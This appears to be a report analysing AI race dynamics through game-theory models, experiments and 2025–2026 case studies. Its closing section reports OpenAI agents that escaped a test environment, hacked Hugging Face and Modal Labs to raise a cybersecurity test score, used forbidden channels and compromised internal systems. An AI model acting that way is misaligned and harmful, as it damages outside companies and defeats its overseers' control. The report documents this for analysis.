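S = S₀ + [ω / (ω + r + λ + β)] × (1/r − S₀) ≈ 0.74 + 0.27 × 9.26 ≈ 3.24

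The fraction in square brackets allows for discounting, erosion and the chance that disaster happens before the news arrives. That chance is two-thirds in this example, because the news takes 2 units of time to arrive on average and disaster takes 1.

The last plan is to *wait for proof*. The firm keeps racing and stops only when it learns that its rival has stopped. If a willing rival has just stopped, this is worth:

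W = (r + ω) / [r × (ω + r + λ − α)] = 0.6 / 0.11 ≈ 5.45

Waiting for proof is worth more than stopping first, because the firm gains on its rival during the delay instead of falling behind. It is worth less than stopping together, because the danger continues until the proof arrives. If the rival is a type that never stops, the proof never comes and the firm races forever, which is worth 1.18.

### How sure a developer has to be

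The table gives each plan's value against each type of rival, then its average value for a firm that thinks there is a 5%, 12% or 25% chance that its rival is willing.

| Plan | Willing rival | Never-stopping rival | Average at 5% | Average at 12% | Average at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race forever beside a rival that won't go first | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop first | 3.24 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
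| Stop at the same moment as a willing rival | 10 | 0.74 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 3.06 |
| Wait for proof while a willing rival stops | 5.45 | 1.18 | 1.39 | 1.69 | 2.25 |

A firm that expects a willing rival to stop today can either stop too or wait for proof. At 5%, waiting is better (1.39 against 1.20). Both firms reason this way, so neither stops and the proof never arrives. At 12%, stopping is better (1.85 against 1.69), so a joint stop is an equilibrium.

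A firm that expects its rival to hold out must either stop first or keep racing. At 12%, racing is better (1.18 against 1.04), so racing forever is an equilibrium too. At 25%, stopping first is better (1.37 against 1.18), so a willing firm would rather stop first than race forever.

Fudenberg and Koh express the boundaries as odds, meaning the probability that the rival is willing divided by the probability that it isn't. Both boundaries depend on R − S₀, the amount a firm loses by stopping beside a rival that never follows:

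- A joint stop is an equilibrium if the odds are at least (R − S₀) / (1/r − W) ≈ 0.436 / 4.545 ≈ 0.096, a probability of about 9%.
- Stopping first is better than racing forever if the odds are above (R − S₀) / (S − R) ≈ 0.436 / 2.067 ≈ 0.211, a probability of about 17%.

If each developer sees less than a 9% chance that its rival would follow if it stopped, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove this by showing that, until a developer hears that its rival has stopped, it always does better to wait than to stop. So even a developer that would follow its rival never stops first. Two developers that would each stop if the other did, but that each see only a 5% chance that the other would do the same, race until disaster strikes without learning anything about each other.

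Between 9% and 17%, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both may stop or both may race forever. To stop together, both firms must expect the same date, which can be any date. Publicly naming one might therefore help, even if the announcement isn't binding. But a firm that planned to wait for proof would also want its rival to believe in the date, so the announcement alone gives the rival little reassurance.

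When the probability is above 17%, willing firms can't all plan to race forever, because each would then do better by stopping first. Each may still keep racing in the hope that the other stops first. The chance that two willing firms race forever is at most the square of 0.211 divided by the odds corresponding to that probability. This limit is about 40% at a probability of 25%, and about 4% at 50%. In another equilibrium, two willing firms stop immediately.

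The square in this limit comes from how silence changes beliefs. If a willing rival has some chance of stopping each day, a firm that hears nothing for a long time becomes more doubtful that its rival is willing. Suppose a willing firm holds out forever with probability s. Its rival's odds that it is willing then fall towards s times their starting value. If those odds remain above 0.211, the rival prefers to stop first and eventually does. Both firms can race forever only if, for each firm, s is at most 0.211 divided by the starting odds. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the square.

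These thresholds are low. In the worked example at the start of the report, Developer A needed to be more than 80% sure that its rival would stop, because it valued racing at 8 and a joint stop at 10. Here racing is worth only 1.18, so stopping is attractive even when the rival probably won't stop. A firm that stops when it is only 12% sure its rival will too still expects disaster with a probability of at least 88%.

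Moderate evidence that a rival is willing to stop can be enough to cross both thresholds. Suppose each firm starts with odds of 0.09 (a probability of about 8%) that its rival is willing to stop, then sees a signal that a willing rival is three times as likely to send as a never-stopping one. The odds rise to 0.27 (about 21%). This moves the firms from a position where every equilibrium ends in disaster to one where racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. An equally strong signal in the other direction would reverse the change.

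### Why faster detection can backfire

Faster detection of a stop makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner and the danger ends sooner. It also makes waiting for proof more attractive, because a firm that will hear almost immediately if its rival stops has little reason to stop at the same time on trust alone.

As the detection rate rises, the probability needed for stopping first therefore falls, while the probability needed for a joint stop rises. At odds of 0.09, these changes affect the two kinds of stopping at different times:

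| Detection rate | Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | A joint stop and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Every equilibrium races to disaster |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

Willing firms can stop together in equilibrium until the detection rate reaches about 0.43, when waiting for proof becomes more valuable than stopping together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only at about 1.79, so raising the detection rate to between those values would end the joint stop without giving either firm a reason to stop first.

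At a detection rate of 2, willing firms may stop one after the other, but the upper bound on the chance that two willing firms race forever is still about 90%. Instant detection would lower that bound only to about 30% at these odds. If each firm puts the probability that its rival is willing below about 4.7%, no detection rate is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

With these values, this harmful effect occurs only if the probability that the rival is willing is between about 7% and 12%. Within that range, making detection faster eliminates stopping altogether, and making it faster still restores it. Above the range, as detection gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile while the joint stop is still an equilibrium. Below it, a joint stop is never an equilibrium, so faster detection cannot eliminate it.

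If the detection rate is below 0.25, the rate of erosion, a firm that expects its rival to stop today does better by stopping slightly late than by waiting indefinitely for proof. The rival can predict this and would also like to stop a little later. When the probability that the rival is willing is below about 7%, this incentive to delay rules out any joint stop, however slow detection is.

In the model, more confidence in the rival moves the firms towards stopping at any detection rate, so it never has this double effect. An inspection that makes each firm more confident that the other is willing to stop is therefore more useful than a system that only reports stops sooner, although in practice the same inspectors might do both.

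### What the numbers leave out

The probabilities of 9% and 17% are illustrations, and different parameter values would give very different thresholds. The chosen values violate one of the paper's conditions, which requires the discount rate to exceed the own gain minus the erosion. The discount rate is 0.1 and the difference is 0.25. The calculations still work because the hazard is larger than the own gain, which keeps the payoffs finite.

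A discount rate of 0.3 would meet the condition. With a detection rate of 0.5 and the other values unchanged, a joint stop then requires a probability of about 19%, and stopping first requires about 47%. A developer that cares less about the distant future gains less from a safe but stagnant market, so it needs more confidence in its rival before it gives up growth.

The two firms are also identical. A real developer may have a large lead or a weaker product, and it may distrust one rival much more than another. More firms make matters worse if all of them must stop for the danger to end. With four rivals, each independently 80% likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is 41%.

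*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, gives another reason to expect more danger when there are more firms. In their model, firms divide resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, which makes catastrophe more likely if one succeeds. When the market is large enough, firms race even though they would lose on average if anyone achieved artificial general intelligence.

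Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that stops can't restart. Anthropic's delay to pretraining had a planned end, so it was not a stop in their model. A rival that responded to it would have had to consider whether Anthropic would stay stopped, which is a question for models of reversible pauses. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also know from the start how dangerous each level of technology is, so a near-disaster would teach them nothing about the hazard.

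The most important assumption may be that stopping ends the danger. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that remains after the last firm stops, as it might if finished systems stayed dangerous in use. Stopping then makes a firm safer only to the extent that further development would have raised the hazard. If the hazard is constant, as in the example above, further development adds no danger, so each firm would keep going even if it were certain that its rival had stopped.

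## Do demonstrations of capability deter rivals or spur them on?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms are always level until one stops. Real developers are often a few months apart, and they learn how far behind or ahead they are when a rival shows what its latest model can do. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how such news affects firms racing for a patent, and their models give opposite results.

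### Giving up or catching up

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert and colleagues described a race in which a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the research it has already done, and each firm can see who is ahead. If the patent isn't valuable enough to pay for two research programmes, a firm with even a tiny head start can drive out its rival, which quits because it knows it will always be less likely to win. Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), using a model without luck in which a firm gives up at once if it can see it will lose.

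The laggard behaves differently if it has a chance of overtaking the leader. In a model by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, a firm can speed up before its rival notices, and two firms that are close together both race hard. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), progress depends partly on luck. The leader tries harder than the laggard, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

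Whether a lagging firm should stay in a race depends heavily on the size of the lead and the distance to the finish. In an invented example, two firms are equally likely to complete the next step, the winner receives 100, and staying in the race costs the laggard 20. The laggard should therefore stay if its chance of winning is above 20%.

| Steps the leader still needs | Steps the laggard still needs | Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard's best choice |
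|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6% | Quit |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | Stay |
| 9 | 10 | 41% | Stay |

A prize for coming second also keeps laggards in the race. If the runner-up receives 30, even the firm with a 6% chance of winning can expect about 34 from staying in, more than its cost of 20.

Most of the conditions in AI favour catching up. Leads are short, and nobody knows where the race ends. Coming second can still be profitable because several AI companies can sell similar models at once, whereas a patent excludes competitors. Progress is also partly hidden. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 and announced them in April, so for two months its rivals couldn't see how far ahead it was. A demonstration may also help laggards directly, by proving that something is possible or by giving them outputs to copy. The iPress article *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, relaying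 Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing ways to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones.

The main reason to expect demonstrations to discourage rivals is that a leading developer might use its AI to extend its lead. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. If only the leader could do this, a gap of a few months would widen and laggards would have less reason to continue. But rivals can use their own models in the same way, so acceleration at one company doesn't establish that it is pulling away.

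### The rush to release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adapts a 1985 model by Fudenberg and Tirole to the decision of when to release an AI system. In the model, a system improves the longer a firm works on it, but the firm that releases first gets more of the market. Each firm fears that the other will release first, so the first release comes earlier than it would without competition.

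Suppose the first firm gets 60% of the market, the discount rate is 0.1, and a model closes the gap to its maximum quality at a rate of 1. In Qi's formulas, a firm alone in the market would wait 2.4 units of time and release at 91% of maximum quality. With a rival, the first release comes at about 0.7, at 51% of maximum quality. Qi says both firms release at this point, but that doesn't follow from the formulas, because the second firm would earn about 0.29 by waiting until 2.4 and about 0.24 by releasing at the same time as the first.

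In this model, a firm hurries when it thinks a rival is about to release and takes its time once the rival has released. Qi cites OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 as an example of the rush, but OpenAI was reacting to a Google AI model already on the market. The theoretical model allows each firm only one release, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a company that loses one contest soon enters another.

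### An experiment with safe and unsafe moves

A laggard can also catch up by taking more risk, which patent-race models mostly leave out. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them to play companies racing for technological supremacy.

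In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the company in front won 100 points, worth £2, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

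A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Participants who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none. Everyone could see both companies' positions, earnings, accumulated risk and last moves.

The table separates the tests that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance from those they devised later. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect.

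| Comparison | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 60% against 90% maximum risk | 56% Unsafe choices in both; d = −0.03 | Registered in advance |
| Participants' appetite for risk in a separate gamble | No significant link with Unsafe choices | Registered in advance |
| 10% maximum risk against the two higher levels | 64% Unsafe against 56%; d = 0.32 to 0.34 | Treatment added after the first results |
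| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe 1.8 to 2.4 times as high | Exploratory |
| One step further behind, after both chose Safe | Odds about 1.3 times as high | Exploratory |
| Chose Unsafe in the first round | Odds of choosing it later 1.2 to 1.3 times as high | Exploratory |

The rival's last move was most clearly associated with what participants did next. At the top of the estimated range, someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70% of the time after the rival did. Part of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs. The regression planned in advance accounts for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe. Its coefficient for the rival's move is 0.28, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057), compared with 0.64 in the most similar exploratory regression.

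The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the result is significant only with a control for first-round choices (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 without it). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate points slightly the other way, with participants who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

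The rules give participants a strong reason to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, two companies that always choose Safe expect 59 points each. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round while the other stays Safe, it wins the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback, so it expects about 99. Because only winners and those who tie face the risk, a participant who is sure to lose can choose Unsafe without penalty. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the hazard threatens both firms, even the one that is behind.

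Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population that gradually copies successful strategies. At a 10% maximum risk, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, while at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy. Developers that copy their rivals' moves in this way would match a rival's restraint, but one reckless move could lead to a series of them.

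The experiment can't show what happens when a rival demonstrates a better model without taking more risk, because an Unsafe move was both progress and risk-taking. It also had no comparison group without competition, because all the participants were in a race.

### What players did in simulated races

The game Intelligence Rising allowed more kinds of response. Its players represent governments and technology companies pursuing AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the game's three lead facilitators, who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

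Players representing companies generally raced, and they often gave safety less priority internally than they claimed to governments. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one side was about to win, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, rather than giving up or trying to catch up. Deception was common even when the players had agreed to slow down.

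The games are good for finding responses that a model with two choices would miss, but they are poor evidence of how often those responses would occur. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is hardly surprising that players raced. No real company or country was at stake, and the findings come from what the facilitators remembered and chose to emphasise. The facilitators also noticed that American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties, which is reason to doubt how well players can imitate leaders of other countries.

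### Telling a reaction from an existing plan

A new model is good evidence of a developer's ability but much weaker evidence of its resolve, since even developers that are willing to stop keep releasing models during the race. But a release can still make restraint harder to agree on, because a joint stop would preserve the leader's lead. A demonstration that one company is well ahead therefore gives the others a reason to refuse a joint stop, even if they trust the leader completely.

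To tell whether a demonstration spurred rivals on, an observer has to know what they would have done anyway. Developers release models so often that some releases will follow any event by chance. If the leading developers together released a notable model every two weeks on average, at random times, there would be a 39% chance of at least one release in the week after a demonstration and a 63% chance within two weeks.

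Developing a leading model takes months, so a company that launches one a few days after a rival's launch can't have developed it in response, though it may have changed the date, price or features. Plans published before the rival's demonstration help show whether it did. It is better evidence of a reaction if the company gave something up to respond, such as by delaying another product. A larger budget or a new training run might also be a reaction, but it would appear only months later, when many other things had changed.

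### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek let anyone download it and published an account of its methods. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value in a day as investors wondered whether developers would need fewer chips than expected. On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on X and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

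OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, in line with a target it had announced in December. In early February, it began showing users more of the model's reasoning, as R1 already did. This change is better evidence of a reaction to R1 than the release is. It also required OpenAI to give something up, because the company had previously hidden most of its models' reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

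R1 didn't persuade the largest American companies to spend less. In early February, Alphabet, Google's parent, announced plans for about $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, up from roughly $52 billion the year before. It had probably settled most of that budget before R1 appeared, so the increase isn't evidence that R1 spurred it on. But Alphabet could still have cut the plan if it had seen R1 as a reason to hold back.

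Amodei responded with an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that DeepSeek's costs roughly fit the existing trend and that restrictions on chip sales to China mattered more than ever. With such restrictions, a leader tries to slow the laggard instead of running faster itself, an option that patent-race models leave out.

### OpenAI's "code red", December 2025

In late 2025, OpenAI had to catch up. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and in early December Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, noted that Google had declared its own "code red" three years earlier, after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

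OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Its executives denied that the model was a response to Gemini 3, saying they had been working on it for many months, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came out that week (Fortune, 2025).

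There is some evidence that OpenAI brought forward the release of GPT-5.2. Before the launch, 9to5Mac's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration* relayed a report that the upgrade would arrive sooner than expected. GPT-5.2 came only 29 days after GPT-5.1, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were 97 days apart. OpenAI could have spent months building the model and still released it a few weeks early. It also had a motive to play down the threat from Google. On launch day, Altman said that Gemini 3 had affected the company's metrics less than it had feared, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 After 'Code Red' Push To Counter Google's Gemini 3*.

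The delays to other products are the clearest evidence of a reaction. OpenAI moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT and, as Windows Central reported, postponed work on advertising and AI agents. Advertising would have brought in money, so postponing it gives rivals stronger evidence of OpenAI's resolve than Altman's remark, quoted in a second article in Fortune (2025), that "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." The company planned to keep these priorities for eight weeks and finish with another product update in late January.

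Rivals should still be careful about how much they infer. Altman said code reds recur and usually last six to eight weeks. A company that drops other projects for two months to defend its main product shows it will compete hard for customers, but it might still stop racing if everyone else did. The reports also describe delayed products, not shortened safety tests, so the code red isn't an example of the Unsafe choice in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

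### The model Anthropic held back, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, but didn't release the model to the public. Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

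The size of the lead Anthropic demonstrated depends on the test. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports that Mythos scored 77.8% on a hard software-engineering benchmark, compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On a mathematics olympiad, the scores were 97.6% and 95.2%. The writer Ramez Naam calculated that Mythos was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models overall. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi thought Naam's comparison was meaningful but still saw a break in Anthropic's own trend. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's analysis meant much.

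Rivals' launches over the next week had mostly been planned already. Meta released its Muse Spark model a day later, far too soon to have built it in response. On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model adapted for defensive security work. Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos, but noted that OpenAI was extending an access programme it had started in February. iPress reported that by 9 April OpenAI was already finishing a security product for selected partners. Mythos may still have affected the timing or presentation of GPT-5.4-Cyber, since adapting an existing model takes much less time than training a new one.

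Anthropic withheld its Mythos models from general release until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei wrote in October that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. In April, thezvi had believed the company, arguing in *Claude Mythos* that a false claim would quickly have backfired because Anthropic had publicly demonstrated numerous bugs and won the cooperation of large technology and security firms.

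A sceptic can see the same decision as publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell makes the company that built it look impressive. Outsiders also couldn't test most of the claims. R&D World reported that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had criticised Anthropic for publishing no false-positive rate for its security tests and no comparison with conventional tools for finding flaws. The blog Tech Trenches lists a series of warnings from Anthropic that came close to product launches or fundraising. Its author admits he can't prove anyone timed them deliberately, and with so many launches and financial events in one year, some would fall close to a warning by chance.

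Anthropic's shortage of computing power is a stronger objection to the view that holding Mythos back was a sacrifice. Mythos was expensive to run, and Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. If it couldn't have served many more customers, it gave up fewer sales than the four-month delay suggests. Holding the model back also made it harder for competitors to copy, and Anthropic could still use it in its own research. The safety concern may still have been sincere, but the decision is a weaker signal of restraint because Anthropic gave up less by making it.

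Sacrifice still seems a better-supported explanation than pure publicity. Anthropic could have advertised Mythos and sold limited access at a high price, and it had partners who could check at least some of the flaws it claimed to have found. For a rival, though, the decision is evidence that Anthropic would hold back a release when it believed it was ahead. Like the later delay to pretraining, it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop development if others did.

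Other evidence points towards resolve. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's $500 billion order for computing power, its in-house chip design team and changes to its safety commitments. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. He also defended what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly, and said this works only if the company is at the frontier. A rival that believes him should expect Anthropic to give up some of a lead for safety, but also to race hard whenever it falls behind.

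## What do accidents and setbacks tell rivals?

A demonstration mainly changes what rivals believe about a developer's ability, but an accident can change several beliefs at once. Suppose a developer's AI system escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers. Rivals may decide that the technology, including their own systems, is more dangerous than they thought. They may decide that the developer is careless. They may also change their minds about whether it will keep racing, depending on whether it slows down afterwards or carries on.

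If a rival learns that the technology is more dangerous than it thought, a joint stop becomes more attractive, but it also seems less likely if the rival sees the developer carry on regardless. Evidence that the developer is careless gives the rival a reason to want the race to end and, if it continues, a reason to make sure that developer doesn't win.

### How a higher hazard changes the race

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard from the start, but we can still use its formulas to calculate how much a warning would reduce the chance of disaster. In the earlier example of two firms that see each other's moves immediately, both may race to a ceiling of about 3.5 units of time. If the hazard is twice what they believe at every level of technology, the chance of disaster before they stop is 95%. An accident that reveals the true hazard early in the race lowers the ceiling to about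 1.7 and the total chance of disaster to 63%. These figures and those in the table below are new calculations from the paper's formulas, not results reported in the paper.

When firms learn of a stop late and doubt each other, a higher hazard also lowers the confidence they need before they stop. The table uses the earlier race with constant rates and a detection rate of 0.5. In it, a hypothetical accident doubles the hazard both firms perceive, from 1 to 2, and changes nothing else.

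| | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of racing forever | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| Value of stopping beside a never-stopping rival | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Value of stopping first beside a willing rival | 3.24 | 2.11 |
| Value of waiting for proof while a willing rival stops | 5.45 | 2.86 |
| Odds needed for a joint stop | 0.096 | 0.016 |
| Odds above which racing forever is no longer an equilibrium | 0.211 | 0.074 |

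A joint stop is worth 10 in both columns, because it ends the danger. Every other outcome loses value. The penalty for stopping when the rival never does also shrinks, from 0.44 to 0.12, because a firm that expects disaster soon has little future growth to give up.

Suppose each firm initially believes there is about an 8% chance (odds of 0.09) that its rival is willing to stop. Before the accident, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Afterwards, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, even though neither firm has changed its opinion of the other. But two firms that are both willing to stop can still race forever, with a probability of up to 67%.

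If the accident also cuts the odds that a developer is willing to stop to 0.01, below the new minimum of 0.016, every equilibrium ends in disaster again. That would take a large loss of confidence. The developer's behavior after the accident would have to be more than 5.6 times as likely from a developer that never stops as from one willing to stop. If it were only two or three times as likely, a joint stop and racing forever would both be equilibria.

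A higher hazard also leaves less time to act. When one willing firm stops first, the chance that disaster strikes before the other finds out rises from two-thirds to 80%. The accident therefore makes firms more willing to stop one after the other, but less likely to do so in time.

All of this holds only if both firms know the new hazard. If only one learns of it, that firm may want a joint stop that its rival would refuse. At odds of 0.09, a rival that still believes the hazard is 1 is better off waiting for proof.

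A public accident might make a developer willing to stop if it had refused because it thought the danger was small. In this example, a firm carries on after its rival has stopped if it believes the hazard is below 0.5, the growth in profit from its own progress. If an accident raises its estimate from 0.4 to 0.8, it would prefer to stop too. A developer that thinks coming second is worse than a disaster would not change its mind so easily.

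### Why some models predict no slowdown

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that many people expect to frighten developers into cooperating, probably wouldn't slow the race. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner takes the whole prize, but a failed deployment ruins both.

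To illustrate with invented figures, suppose deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 100, and there is a 50% chance that the system is safe. If it isn't, the result is ruin, and each player loses 100. A player that deploys first can expect −10 on average (50 − 50 − 10), while one that lets its rival go first can expect −50. Each therefore wants to deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Now suppose a warning shot convinces both players that each would lose 200 from ruin. The averages fall to −60 and −100, but going first is still better by 40. The larger loss doesn't change this gap because a player suffers it whoever causes the ruin.

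The argument depends on at least one player deploying. If neither did, each would get 0, which is better than −10. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, willing firms can end the danger by both stopping. This difference over whether a joint stop is possible largely explains why the two models give different results for warning shots.

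An accident is also usually better evidence of how likely a disaster is than of how bad it would be, and the likelihood doesn't cancel out of the advantage of going first. If an accident lowers both players' estimate of the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 25%, that advantage falls from 40 to 15. At 10% it disappears. Tan's own formula for when players deploy also depends on the likelihood of disaster, so the model supports pessimism about accidents less than its conclusion suggests.

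Tan's point about carelessness is more worrying, because it implies that a warning shot can speed up a developer that considers itself safer than its rivals. Two developers can easily both think this. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. It expects going first to make ruin less likely, so the loss from ruin no longer cancels out. If that loss rises from 100 to 200, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 90. Tan argues that a warning shot would slow the race only if it led to new rules, such as making developers liable for unsafe deployment or requiring the winner to share its gains.

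The same accident may confirm whatever people already believed. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book opposing the development of superintelligence, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. The page argues that if a disaster did lead humanity to end the race, it would probably be because people were already worried about superintelligence. This is speculation, but it gives a reason to doubt that all developers would draw the same conclusion from a shocking accident.

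### Warnings that rivals don't believe

Everyone can see a public accident, but a developer often discovers dangers privately, through its own tests. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, considers two competing laboratories, each with a private warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

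One result is that laboratories wait for too much evidence before they act, because they fear losing their position in the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety project costs $10 million and would prevent a disaster that would cost the laboratory $100 million. Without competition, the laboratory should start the project once it thinks the disaster is more than 10% likely. If a rival would use the time to pull ahead, costing the laboratory another $40 million, the laboratory should wait until the probability exceeds 50%. A warning that puts the probability at 30% would justify the project if both laboratories took part, but neither will start alone. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap", after hysteresis, the tendency of a system to stay in its current state after conditions have changed.

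Sharing the evidence might get both laboratories to act, but only if the rival believes it. A laboratory that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate, so even an honest warning can seem deceptive. The paper finds that a laboratory can undermine trust in shared evidence by sharing only some of it to make a warning seem more severe.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A test for it raises the alarm 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If a laboratory runs one test and always publishes the result, an alarm raises the rival's estimate to 69%. But if the laboratory runs ten independent tests and publishes only one result, choosing an alarm if there is one, it will have an alarm to publish 65% of the time even when there is no danger. A rival that knows this raises its estimate to only 28% when it sees the alarm.

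Selective laboratories also make honest ones less believable. If the rival thinks half of all laboratories behave this way but can't tell which ones, an alarm raises its estimate to 39%, even when the alarm comes from a laboratory that ran a single test. That may be too low to persuade the rival to start a safety project.

The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves, because exaggeration is risky if they would soon find out. This is a problem for a developer with a long lead, which is likely to encounter a new danger before its rivals have a comparable system on which to check the claim. Anthropic was in this position when it announced Mythos and outsiders couldn't test most of its claims.

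A developer may also have reasons to play down a danger. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* compares AI companies with the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. It describes how companies can influence which research is done, control who sees the results, shape how people interpret them, and avoid acknowledging them. A rival therefore has to consider what the developer stands to gain from what it says. The rival has reason to be somewhat suspicious of a warning that would make competitors slow down, and can more easily believe an admission that could lose the developer customers or bring legal trouble.

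AI companies already have a credibility problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that they have warned of extreme danger for years while their business has kept growing. In the summer of 2026, however, they also had accidents to report.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

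OpenAI published its full findings on 26 August. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with their tasks' goals. The models had communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

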